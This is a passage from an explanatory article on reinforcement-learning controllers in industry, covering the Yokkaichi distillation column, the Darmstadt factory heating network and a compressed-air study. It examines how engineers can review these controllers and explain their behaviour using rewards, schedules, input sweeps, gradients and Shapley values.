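Q(x) ≈ w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …

where x is the present state together with a candidate action, and x₁, x₂ and so on come from training. With a common choice of kernel, the score is 1 for identical situations and close to 0 for very different ones. The estimate for a column level of 48% on a frosty morning then rests mostly on training at similar levels and temperatures.

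"Factorial" refers to the actions. With five possible moves per valve, two valves give 25 combinations and ten valves give nearly ten million. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, factorise the action space so that the program doesn't have to treat every combination as a separate action. If each valve is a separate factor, ten valves need only 50 entries. They tested a close relative of FKDPP on a simulated vinyl acetate plant, where it increased production and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. With two valves, factorising only reduces the entries from 25 to 10, so the cautious updates and the kernel probably matter more for the column at Yokkaichi.

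A smaller experiment shows the method on real equipment. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, ran the version without factorisation on a training rig in which water flows through three tanks in turn. The program worked a valve above the first tank and had to keep the last one 30% full. This is hard to do by hand because each valve movement takes time to reach the last tank. Every two seconds the program moved the valve by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points, and its reward was:

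R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

The controller therefore earned 3 points per step at the target and 2.5 at a level of 25% or 35%. After 30 trials, about four hours of learning, it settled in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID loop. Its average level was slightly high, at 31.4%, while the PID loop averaged 29.96%. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID loop with a 1942 rule that tends to produce overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap in settling time. When the learned controller read the instruments once per step instead of four times, it could not hold the level steady, and results varied widely over ten repeats.

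In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the inventors of FKDPP, also puts the number of trials at around 30 and attributes the low number to the plant-control knowledge that Yokogawa built into the algorithm. Such short training helps with auditing because engineers who dislike a policy can change the reward and quickly train another.

### What an engineer can read in the policy

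The reward is the easiest part of the system to read, since an engineer can't read the finished policy like a PID formula. On the three-tank rig, the reward shows at once that training counted only the level, so the policy was not trained to limit valve movement. Takamitsu Matsubara, the NAIST professor who worked on the algorithm, says in the adoption announcement from Yokogawa (2023) that building process knowledge into the reward makes the controller reliable.

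An engineer could also have the software list Q for every candidate move at a given moment. The list might show that opening a valve by 1 point scored 412 and leaving it alone scored 409. These scores show which move the policy prefers and by how much, but not the physical reason. The kernel provides a little more information, because the terms that contribute most to the sum identify the training situations behind the choice. This works less well in the version by Zhu and colleagues, which approximates the kernel to handle many measurements and so no longer compares the current situation directly with stored cases.

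The companies have not published the Yokkaichi controller's reward, inputs or kernel, and they have not said whether anyone there examined Q in this way. Yokogawa's (2022) announcement of the first field test, issued jointly with JSR, lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits but does not define the term.

Much of the explaining may have been done more simply, as it was on the rig. There, Takami and colleagues saw from the plotted curves that the controller opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the level reached 30%. Given the reward, they concluded that it had learned when to start closing the valve to spend as long as possible at the target. Their account is convincing, and they reached it without looking inside the policy.

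### Review, then six months of advice

The column's controller was trained on a simulator. Yokogawa wrote in 2022 that the plant model was built from design information, while Control Global reported that it was built from actual plant data. The team may well have used both. The difference matters because years of fouling and modification can make a column respond differently from its design, which would widen the gap between simulation and plant already seen on the factory heating network.

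Engineers then reviewed the controller against past and live plant data. They asked whether control was stable, what the controller did during past plant problems, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. Past data can help with only some of these questions, because a log records how the column responded to the valve movements that operators made. Engineers can use it to work out what the controller would have done instead, but not how the column would have responded.

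The team went back to training if the controller's behaviour was difficult to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Explanation was therefore a condition for going further, a more definite role than it has in most research on the subject. However, the evidence for this is one sentence in a sponsored article, and the companies have not said what the engineers counted as an adequate explanation.

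That matters a great deal because engineers who accepted any explanation that made sense for the process would have checked its plausibility but not its faithfulness. The companies also haven't said who made the decision, whether anyone wrote the explanations down, or how many versions failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the review rejected several bad controllers or approved the first one.

There is some reason to think the review was serious. Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering on the plant's side, and Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project at Yokogawa, had worked together on a committee that wrote guidelines for Japan's economy ministry on how to evaluate the reliability of AI in plant safety.

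The controller then spent about six months in advisory mode, far longer than the two to three weeks usual for commissioning an MPC. It recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If recommendations came every 15 minutes, operators saw roughly 17,500 of them. Sakura credits the long period with reducing the risk and helping operators "understand and trust the model".

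In advisory mode, operators entered only the recommended settings they accepted, so the column's response to the ones they refused was never tested. Under direct control, the controller would apply those too. The companies have not released the share of recommendations that operators refused, which would be one of the most informative figures in the case.

### Direct control and the phone calls

The controller began controlling the valves on 17 January 2022. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, the existing DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation at any time. JSR and Yokogawa had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

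During operation, the limits and interlocks bounded the risk from any faulty behavior that the review had missed, provided they covered it. The companies have not published the limits or how often the controller reached them, so outsiders cannot tell how many valve movements came from the policy alone.

During the first 35 days, uneasy operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The earlier advisory period had evidently not prepared everyone for what the controller would do on its own. The calls also suggest that some operators wanted permission before using the cut-out. Waiting for permission may do no harm on a slow process, but a plant that counts operator intervention as a safeguard should make clear that operators can use the cut-out without asking.

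Plant staff say that operators are now comfortable with the controller, that it sometimes makes valve movements no human would think of, and that people can learn from watching it. This seems slightly inconsistent with a review that sent the controller back to training when its behaviour was unexplained. Perhaps engineers could explain the surprising movements after studying them, as Takami and colleagues did with the early valve closing on the rig. If so, the operators on the phone needed that explanation at the time, and the companies describe no display that would have given it to them. The operators' confidence seems to have come mostly from seeing the column run well.

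### Forty per cent of which steam

The first run lasted 35 days, until 21 February 2022. According to the companies, nobody had to take over manually and all the product met its specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of a year, through seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in feed composition. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years with no problems caused by the model. Staff report that it keeps the level within 5% of the target, and they would like to reduce that to about 2%.

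The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column consumes. For example, if the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut would save 1.6 tonnes an hour, or 16% of the total. The companies give no tonnages. *Smart control, real impact*, by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), all from Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, omits the qualification and reports a cut of about 40% for the controlled column.

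The comparison with manual operation also limits what we can conclude about reinforcement learning from the 40% figure. An operator who adjusts the valves every 15 minutes probably leaves a margin for changes between adjustments. Any automatic controller that adjusted both valves together and more often could run closer to the best point and save some of the same steam. The 40% measures what ENEOS gained by automating the task. Nobody has published a trial of a good MPC on this column, which would show how much of that gain required a learned controller.

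The accounts also disagree about which controller was running. The 2023 announcement presents the controller as robust because the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown. But Yokogawa's customer story describes a new version, "with even higher stability", that started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. The old model might still have been usable even though the team chose to replace it. An auditor would still need to know whether the new version went through the same review and another period in advisory mode, because an explanation of the January policy may not apply to its replacement.

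### From one column to a standard product

The Yokkaichi column runs on CENTUM, Yokogawa's DCS. Donepudi and colleagues describe the learned controller as running on a separate station that exchanges data with the DCS. Yokogawa has since built this kind of control into the DCS. On 17 November 2026, Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM with "AI control" and "AI estimation" as standard functions, on sale from 19 November. When Yokogawa (2025) introduced the Release 7 series, it named FKDPP as its autonomous control AI and cited the adoption at a chemical plant as experience of combining FKDPP with CENTUM. Several coordinated FKDPP agents now also work at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Yokogawa (2025).

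A standard function should make a learned controller easier to install, but another plant would still need people who know its own process to check the controller. At Yokkaichi, engineers who knew the column had to judge whether a valve movement made sense, and operators spent half a year comparing recommendations with what they would have done themselves. Kanokogi told Hydrocarbon Processing in 2022 that Yokogawa's next task was to streamline the safety steps so that customers could test and deploy the technology as quickly as possible. The six-month advisory period is an obvious step to shorten, but even after six months some operators at Yokkaichi asked whether they could switch the controller off.

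## The factory heating network in Darmstadt

At the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, a learned controller ran a real factory heating network for only three days, but the researchers published its inputs, actions, reward terms and results. The learned controller at Yokkaichi has run for years, but its owners have published little about how it works. The Darmstadt controller performed better than the network's ordinary controller in simulation but worse on the real equipment. It also ran the network quite differently from the controller it replaced.

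A team led by Tobias Lademann ran the experiment for *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, a 2026 paper accepted by Advances in Applied Energy. Lademann and colleagues then used the experiment as the worked example in their study of why such deployments are hard.

### Two heat and power units, a boiler and two stores

The university's ETA Research Factory has three thermal networks at different temperatures, and the experiment used the high-temperature heating network. The weather hardly affects that network, so researchers can repeat an experiment under nearly the same conditions.

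Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a condensing boiler burns gas for heat alone. The factory uses the electricity or sells it to the grid. The network also has two hot-water stores. A controller can charge or discharge the active storage, but it cannot directly control the buffer storage, which sits between the heat producers and the consumers.

The active storage matters because electricity prices change through the day. Suppose a heat and power unit makes 10 kW of electricity and 20 kW of heat. If it runs for three hours when electricity is worth 30 cents per kWh instead of 10, it earns €6 more from the same gas. If the network doesn't need the heat then, the store has to hold 60 kWh until it does.

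The target temperature for the water at the top of the buffer is 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when the network only heats the building. The operating constraint applies to the middle of the buffer, which must stay between 45 and 85 °C during production and between 40 and 85 °C otherwise.

### A choice among 81 combinations every three minutes

The learned controller works at the supervisory level, where it decides which machines run and at what setpoint. Local controllers on the factory's programmable logic controller, an industrial control computer, still handle pumps, valves and temperature loops. Every 180 seconds, the learned controller switches each heat and power unit and the boiler off or to one of two preset levels, and sets the active storage to discharge, idle or charge. Three options for each of the four components give 81 combinations.

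The controller's inputs are three temperatures from each thermal store, the total heat demand, the state of each machine, how long the heat and power units have been running, the production mode, the factory's electricity demand and current energy prices. The team left out forecasts, although the site could have supplied them.

The reward combines the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for temperature deviations, switching machines on, runtimes below the minimum and ending a training run early. The team weighted the penalties relative to the costs, using the existing rule-based controller as a reference. Training took place in simulated weeks of 3,360 decisions each.

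An action mask is one of two mechanisms that restrict the policy from outside. The manufacturer asks for an average runtime of at least three hours per start for the heat and power units, because frequent starts wear them out. The mask makes three hours the minimum for every run by removing "off" from the policy's options for the 60 decisions after a start. An engineer who sees a unit running two hours after a start therefore can't conclude that the policy would have kept it on without the mask.

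The other mechanism is a fallback to the rule-based controller, which takes over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer crosses its limits. The learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. Unlike an interlock that shuts everything down, the fallback keeps the plant supplied with heat. But it responds only to those limits, so during production the water at the top of the buffer could stay at 60 °C, 10 K below target, without triggering it, as long as the middle stayed above 45 °C.

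Commands sent during a takeover, like those from a safety layer, don't come from the policy, so the log has to mark them. Lademann and colleagues include the takeovers in the real-world results, which is fair because they would happen in a factory too, but don't report how many there were.

### Better in simulation, worse on the real network

Lademann and colleagues compared the two controllers over 90 simulated days and over three days each on the real network.

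| Measure | Better if | Rule-based, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rule-based, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | lower | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply deviation (K) | lower | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | higher | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| System wear, as runtime (h) | higher | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | lower | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
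| Summed reward | higher | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

Operating cost is the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, minus the value of the electricity the network generates. Supply deviation measures how far the temperature at the top of the buffer falls below its target, and temperatures above the target do not count. Efficiency is the useful heat and electricity produced divided by the gas and electricity consumed. System wear is measured as the average runtime of the heat and power units, so a higher number means less wear.

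In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18% compared with the rule-based controller and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real network, only its emissions were still slightly better. Its costs were about 4% higher than the rule-based controller's, and it missed the target by more than three times as much. This deviation accounts for most of the difference in summed reward.

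Three days is a short test, especially for measuring runtimes. The second heat and power unit never ran under the learned controller, so the average runtime of 10.8 hours comes from at most six complete runs of the first unit in 72 hours. One run cut short would change the average noticeably.

The researchers reproduced the heat demand, the operating mode and the factory's electricity use in both real tests, but they could not make the stores start at the same temperatures. If a 10 m³ store started one test 20 K warmer than in the other, it would hold about 230 kWh of extra heat, which would add nothing to that test's energy cost. Over 90 days this would hardly matter, but over three days it could shift both the cost and the reward. Lademann and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing the summed rewards of the real tests, and they normalise the other measures to make the comparison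 fairer.

Even so, the rule-based controller had a supply temperature deviation of 1.1 K both in simulation and in reality, while the learned controller's deviation rose from 0.9 K to 3.5 K. If the real test had simply been harder, both controllers should have done worse, so the learned controller's larger deviation probably has something to do with how its policy used the network.

### What the simulator may have got wrong

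An earlier version of the simulator, described by Lademann, Clement and colleagues in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, underestimated electricity consumption by 13.3% and gas consumption by 11.6% over 24 hours. For the learned controller, the team tuned the simulator to plant data and reported errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. Several of the tuned parameters ended at the edge of their permitted ranges, which often means they are compensating for another error, such as a missing effect or a faulty meter.

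Energy totals are also a weak test for this purpose, because a simulator can predict two days of gas use to within 5% and still be wrong about how fast the top of the buffer cools when the storage switches from charging to discharging. The earlier validation compared the simulator with the real network under the conventional controller. If the later tuning used similar data, nobody had checked the simulator under the frequent storage switching that the learned controller later produced.

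The stores are hard to simulate and measure because hot water floats on cold water in layers. If a tank's three sensors sit at one sixth, one half and five sixths of its height, and only the top one reads hot, the hot water could fill anything from a sixth to half of the tank. Two tanks with identical readings can therefore hold very different amounts of heat, and the policy can't distinguish between them.

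Frequent switching might also mix the layers more in the real tank than in the model, which would leave cooler water at the top. That would fit the 3.5 K, but the published results can't confirm it. An engineer could check by comparing all three temperatures in the simulated and real tanks in the minutes after each switch.

*Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control* (Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik, 2026) describes a prolonged deployment in several district-heated buildings that did not need detailed modelling. Lademann and colleagues think learning on the real network is feasible in Darmstadt too, but only with methods that explore safely and learn from little data. They also plan to train on recorded operating data.

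### The unit that never ran

In both simulation and reality, the learned controller kept the active storage on all the time and switched it frequently between charging and discharging. The second heat and power unit stayed off throughout in both cases, so a broken unit or a bad connection on the real network can't be the explanation.

The storage pattern does have a physical benefit. Suppose the buffer holds 5 m³ and the consumers draw 50 kW more than the machines supply. With the buffer alone, the water would cool by 8.6 K in an hour, but with an active store of 20 m³ sharing the load, it would cool by only 1.7 K. Lademann and colleagues describe this as an increase in the system's effective thermal inertia, which makes operation more stable. But because the store constantly charged and discharged to steady the temperature, it did not save heat for later, so the controller made no use of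 changing electricity prices.

Lademann and colleagues suspect three connected causes, one of which is that the policy receives no forecasts. At noon, its inputs include the current price of 10 cents but give no indication that the price will be 30 cents in the evening. MPC can shift loads because it uses predictions, as *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes for home heating and cooling. In Darmstadt, a price forecast would have been the most useful kind, and also the easiest to provide because the tariff follows the day-ahead market, which sets each hour's price the day before.

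They also suspect that the reward's weights and the delay before savings appear are part of the cause. Letting the water cool slightly at noon to keep a unit available for the evening brings an immediate temperature penalty, while the €6 saving comes hours later. If the temperature penalty is large compared with the money terms, keeping the temperature steady earns a higher reward, regardless of what the factory's owner would prefer.

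The remaining possible cause is the discount factor. With a decision every three minutes, there are 480 decisions in a day, so even a factor of 0.99 reduces the value of a saving 24 hours away to less than 1%. A saving six hours away keeps 30% of its value. With a factor of 0.999, a saving 24 hours away keeps 62%. The interval between decisions matters as much as the factor. With one decision every 15 minutes, a factor of 0.99 would leave 38% after a day. The team used an automatic search to choose the factor and judged each candidate by its undiscounted reward. The search could therefore have selected a larger factor if it had helped, provided the search range included one, so discounting is unlikely to be the full explanation.

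These suspicions are reasonable, but Lademann and colleagues report no experiment that distinguishes between them. The obvious test would be to retrain the controller three times, once with day-ahead prices among its inputs, once with different weights and once with a larger discount factor, and see which version starts charging the storage before expensive hours.

None of the three directly explains why the second unit stayed off. The mask might have contributed, because a policy tries actions almost at random early in training, and each accidental start of a second unit commits the policy to three hours of heat that the network may not need. The policy could have learned to avoid that unit before learning when it would be useful. Or the choice may be partly arbitrary, since training could have settled on either unit if the two are nearly interchangeable and one is usually enough. Retraining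 from different random starting points would test this, because an arbitrary preference should sometimes fall on the other unit.

### Lower cost with three and a half times as many starts

In simulation, the summed reward improved by 27%, but the average runtime per start fell from 15.6 to 4.4 hours. The number of starts per 1,000 hours of operation therefore rose from 64 to 227.

A weighted sum allows this because the reward penalized each start, but savings elsewhere evidently outweighed the penalty. The mask guaranteed runs of at least three hours, and the average of 4.4 hours is close enough to that minimum to suggest that many runs ended soon after the mask allowed it. The controller still met the manufacturer's minimum, and whether the extra starts were worthwhile depends on how much each one adds to maintenance costs and shortens engine life. If the penalty's weight was too low, the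 learned controller scored well while making starts whose maintenance costs the reward understated.

The source of the simulated savings is not obvious either. Raising efficiency from 69.7% to 72.1% cuts the energy needed for the same output by about 3%, which probably accounts for only part of the 18% reduction in cost. The controller did not exploit volatile prices. It may have made better use of the electricity from the first unit or used the boiler less, but the totals can't show which.

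### Explaining days of operation

The learned controller made 1,440 decisions during the three-day test. An explanation tool might give a sensible reason for each one, such as that the storage began charging because the buffer was warm or began discharging because demand had risen. An engineer could accept all 1,440 explanations and still not know why the storage never held heat for the evening. The second unit is even harder to explain this way because it never did anything that would prompt an engineer to ask why.

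Lademann and colleagues recognise this when they write that "the challenge is broader than explaining individual control actions". They expect that even a controller that performs well may lose operators' acceptance if it operates very differently from what they are used to. They do not test an explanation method or report a study with operators.

The most useful starting point is probably a plain schedule covering at least a week, with one row for each machine and one for the storage, showing when each was on, charging or discharging. The idle second unit would stand out. Plots below the schedule, on the same time axis, would show the store temperatures with their targets and limits, the heat demand and the electricity price. From these, the engineer could see whether the storage switches between charging and discharging whenever the buffer temperature drifts by a few degrees, regardless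 of the price. The rule-based controller's schedule for the same period would show what had changed. The display would also need to mark when the mask or the fallback determined the action.

The terms of the reward belong on the same time axis. Running totals for energy cost, temperature penalties and starts would show where the simulated savings came from and how much of them the extra starts offset. These totals simply add up rewards already received. Researchers have tried a different technique on four connected tanks, splitting the reward that a controller *expects* from an action.

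Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, took a similar approach with a simulated cooling plant in the metal-processing industry. For both the learned and the rule-based controller, they plotted one day of water temperatures and the on and off periods of pumps, chillers and cooling towers. The plots showed that the learned controller let the water run warmer within its limits and cooled it with short bursts from one chiller instead of running both chillers continuously. They then computed attributions for the chiller whose behaviour had changed most.

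Electricity price was also among the least influential inputs there. Stobert and colleagues conclude that internal temperatures matter more than outside signals for running this plant. The attributions support a narrower claim, that price has little influence on *this policy*. A policy that had failed to learn how to use prices would produce the same result, and the Darmstadt heating network shows that this can happen.

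The plots also cover only one day, a hot one in September from the training period. The controller saved 40% that day, compared with 29% over that year and 15.7% over a year outside the training data. The difference between the controllers is easy to see on such a day, but an engineer deciding whether to commission a controller would learn more from a day when it performed badly. Stobert and colleagues leave analysis over several days and seasons to future work.

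Schedules show what the controller does but not why. An engineer can find out some of the reasons by changing one thing in the simulator and rerunning the whole week. If the policy uses electricity prices, a flat price should change its schedule. Raising the heat demand step by step would show whether the second unit ever starts, and whether it starts before the water gets too cold. Forcing that unit on during the most expensive hours would show what is lost by leaving it off. These tests compare strategies over days, so they can answer questions that comparing two actions at 10:03 cannot.

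The team's open dataset, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, includes real monitoring data recorded every 60 seconds. It covers the learned controller, an MPC and a market-based controller, in which the machines bid against each other to supply heat. Outside engineers can therefore compare how controllers with and without an explicit model used the same storage.

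Simple rules may be enough to improve a heating network's schedule without a neural policy. Theisinger, Frank and Weigold (2024), in *Systematic Development of Application-Oriented Operating Strategies*, calculated optimal schedules for a simulated system with one heat and power unit and three heat pumps, then extracted simple rules from them. The rules put the machines in an order, and each may start only once the one before it is fully loaded. Operating costs were 5.4 to 37.0% lower than with the baseline strategy and comparable to those of MPC. Under such a rule, an operator who asks why the second machine has been off for three days can check whether the first reached full load in that time. The rules are less flexible, since engineers may have to derive them again after a large change in energy contracts or equipment.

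## Compressed air: testing a neural controller against physics

Factories use compressed air to drive tools, clamps and valves. The pressure in the storage tank rises when the compressors supply more air than the factory uses and falls when they supply less. The physics is simple enough that an engineer knows in advance how a controller should react to low pressure or rising demand. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses three tests to check a neural policy against these expectations. The policy controlled only simulated compressors, but the simulator used data from a real factory.

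### Three compressors and a 25-second forecast

The tool factory has three 30 kW compressors. One runs at a fixed speed, so it is either on or off, and the other two run at variable speeds. The tanks and pipes hold about 5 m³ of air. The researchers recorded pressure, flows and power every five seconds for about two weeks and used the measurements to set up the simulator.

At each five-second step, the policy receives the tank pressure, a forecast of air demand and the current level of each compressor. It returns a setpoint for each compressor, and lower-level controllers carry out these setpoints. The forecast covers one, three or five steps, which is at most 25 seconds. Bezold and colleagues also trained a simpler version with a single variable-speed compressor.

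The researchers report that the policy anticipates demand, but only seconds ahead. The policy has no separate measurement of present demand, so the first forecast value is its only direct information about how much air the factory is using. Following that value is much like ordinary feedforward control, in which a controller acts on a measured disturbance before the controlled variable has moved. A working plant would also need a source of forecasts, and these would sometimes be wrong. The researchers leave forecast errors to future work.

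In a replay of one representative day's recorded demand, the learned controller ran at a lower average pressure than the installed one, stayed below the system's 8 bar limit and used about 4% less energy. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* that evaluations of learned controllers are often narrow, and this one-day test is very narrow. Bezold and colleagues leave longer comparisons to future work because their subject is explanation.

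Lower pressure alone could account for the 4% saving. By a common rule of thumb, lowering the pressure by one bar cuts a compressor's energy use by about 7%, so a 4% saving would take a reduction of just under 0.6 bar. An engineer might get the same result by lowering the setpoint of the installed controller, whose design is confidential. The saving is also smaller than the 6% error in electricity use that remained in the Darmstadt simulator after tuning.

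The source of the 4% saving is also unclear. The simulator gives each variable-speed compressor a curve of power against flow. If that curve doesn't change with pressure, running at lower pressure saves nothing in the simulation, and the saving must come from something else, such as a better division of load among the compressors.

### A reward with no penalty for low pressure

The printed reward is:

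R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

energy cost = Σ Pᵢ × (Δt / 3600) × electricity price

pressure penalty = α × max(0, p / p_ref − 1)

Pᵢ is the power of compressor i in kilowatts, Δt is the length of a step in seconds, p is the tank pressure and p_ref is the reference pressure. At €0.20 per kWh, running two compressors at full power for one step costs 1.7 cents. A pressure 4% above the reference adds a penalty of 0.04α, and pressure at or below it adds nothing. The switching penalty applies when the fixed-speed compressor starts and stops more often than its manufacturer allows.

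Every term in the reward is a penalty, so the best possible reward is zero, and a policy can get very close to zero by switching off all three compressors. They then use no electricity and cause no overpressure, but the factory runs out of air. At a demand of 0.1 m³/s of free air (air measured at atmospheric pressure), the tank would lose about one bar every 50 seconds.

The trained policy does not do this, so training must have included something missing from the printed formula. The code may contain another penalty, or a rule that ends a training run when the pressure gets too low. Such a rule would not be enough by itself, because each further step lowers the total reward and a policy could gain by failing early.

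The engineer would therefore ask what minimum pressure the factory needs at its most distant machine, how much pressure the pipes lose on the way there, whether any machine uses air to clamp a workpiece, and how long the simulated pressure spent below that minimum. The paper reports that the controller kept the pressure within the upper limit but gives no corresponding result for a lower one. This omission also makes the energy figure harder to interpret, because a controller can always save energy by supplying too little air.

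The switching penalty raises a different problem. The simulator gives the compressor an hourly allowance of starts and refills it a little at each step, but the policy does not receive the remaining allowance as an input. An operator who asks why the compressor stayed off may need to know that it had used up its starts for the hour. An attribution cannot show this because it only divides credit among the policy's inputs.

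The simulator's pressure equation also deserves a check:

next pressure = p + ΔV × p / V

ΔV is the net volume of air added during the step, and V is the storage volume. The equation is correct if ΔV is measured at tank pressure. But the published plots show flows up to about 0.14 m³/s for the three compressors. Even a perfect compressor would need about 280 kW to deliver that much air measured at tank pressure, and these three total 90 kW. The flows are therefore almost certainly free air, measured at atmospheric pressure, and the equation as printed would change the tank pressure eight or nine times too fast. The code may well convert the flow first. If it doesn't, none of the three tests would reveal the mistake, because they check only the policy and not the simulator.

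### Sweeping demand at fixed pressure

The most direct test is an input sweep. The researchers held the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded how much air the policy commanded. The feed-reading test on the heated tank works the same way but compares only two values.

The policy's output broadly rose with demand and was higher when the pressure was lower, as an engineer would expect. The rise was smooth with one compressor but came in jumps with three. Bezold and colleagues interpret the jumps as the policy bringing in another compressor once demand passes a threshold, as conventional compressor controls do.

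The plots are in bar and m³/s, so plant staff can read them without knowing about neural networks and can notice details that an average would hide. With a three-step forecast, total output seems to level off at roughly 0.1 m³/s, while with one-step and five-step forecasts it reaches about 0.14. The three-step policy may be leaving a compressor partly idle even at very high demand, much as the Darmstadt policy never used its second heat and power unit. This may be harmless at these pressures, but an engineer would want to know whether it also happens when the tank pressure is low.

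The sweep does not cover that case. Three of its five pressures are above the 8 bar limit and the lowest is only 0.1 bar below it. Sweeps at 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0 bar would be more useful, since the printed reward does not penalise low pressure.

A sweep records the policy's own output, so it is faithful for the states it covers, but the network's memory complicates this. Bezold and colleagues describe the policy as Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the present state. However, their final network includes a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, which carries information from one step to the next. Such a network can respond differently to 7.9 bar after a minute of falling pressure than after a minute of rising pressure. If the researchers cleared the memory before each test state, the curves show how the controller behaves just after it is switched on.

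### Average gradients over 800 states

A sweep can change only one or two inputs at a time. To compare all the inputs, the researchers calculated how strongly the policy's output reacts to a very small change in each:

Gⱼ = (1/N) × Σ |∂π(sᵢ) / ∂sⱼ|

Here π is the policy, sᵢ is one of N = 800 random states, and sⱼ is an input such as pressure. The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to that input. The formula averages the magnitude of this slope over all the states.

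These slopes are the policy's gains, but the formula drops their signs, which engineers check first when they review a gain matrix. A policy that increased output by 0.02 m³/s for every 0.1 bar of excess pressure would raise the tank pressure until the relief valve opened, yet it would get the same score as one that reduced output by that amount. Engineers can see this fault in the sweeps but not in a bar chart of average gradients.

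The scores also depend on how the software scales the inputs. If it measured pressure in units ten times as large, the slope for pressure would also be ten times as large, although the controller would behave the same. Bezold and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no direct meaning in physical units. Signed slopes in m³/s per bar would be more useful to an engineer.

In reinforcement learning, gradient methods have mostly been applied to policies that act on images. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that some of these methods can give different attributions for two models with identical outputs. They prefer Shapley values, which follow from a few conditions on how to share credit.

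### Sharing out the credit

The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the result of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. In a controller, the inputs take the place of the people. The calculation starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time and records how much the output changes each time. The order of revealing affects the changes, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order:

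φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j, n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the output when no inputs are known.

A made-up controller for a larger plant shows the arithmetic. It calculates the air supply in m³/s as:

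f = 0.5 − 2p + 0.6d

where p is the pressure above target in bar and d is the forecast demand as a fraction of its maximum. The baseline is p = 0 and d = 0.5, and an unknown input takes its baseline value. At the moment, p is 0.2 and d is 0.9. The last column of the table shows the output when one compressor is out of service and the others can supply no more than 0.7 m³/s.

| Known inputs | Output without limit | Output with limit of 0.7 |
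|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pressure only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Demand only | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Without the limit, revealing the pressure lowers the output by 0.40 whether it is revealed first or second, so its Shapley value is −0.40. Revealing the demand always adds 0.24, so its Shapley value is 0.24. The two values sum to −0.16, which is the change in output from 0.80 to 0.64.

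With the limit, the order matters. Revealing the pressure lowers the output by 0.30 if it comes first (from 0.70 to 0.40) and by 0.06 if it comes second (from 0.70 to 0.64), so its value is the average, −0.18. Revealing the demand adds nothing if it comes first, because the output is already at 0.70, and adds 0.24 if it comes second, so its value is +0.12.

Both attributions have fallen by at least half, yet the controller supplies 0.64 m³/s in either case and would respond to slightly higher demand in the same way. The limit is inactive at the present output, but it affects the attributions because it is active at the baseline and in one of the combinations used in the calculation. An engineer who saw only "demand: +0.12" could wrongly conclude that the controller responds weakly to demand.

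The result is worse when the limit is active. If the pressure returns to its target while demand stays at 0.9, the formula gives 1.04 m³/s but the plant can supply only 0.70. The baseline output is also 0.70, so both Shapley values are zero. The arithmetic is correct, but an operator would read that neither pressure nor demand mattered while the factory was running short of air. A useful explanation would be "Supply is at its limit of 0.70 m³/s because one compressor is out of service. Demand requires 1.04, so the pressure may fall." MPC can identify such a limit from its multipliers. For a neural policy, the software has to check separately whether any outputs are at a limit and report any that are in the explanation.

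Moving the limit from the policy to a lower-level controller does not help, because the attributions would then explain a command for 1.04 m³/s that the plant never carried out. Their values would again be −0.40 and +0.24, or +0.24 for demand at the target pressure.

### What the attributions showed

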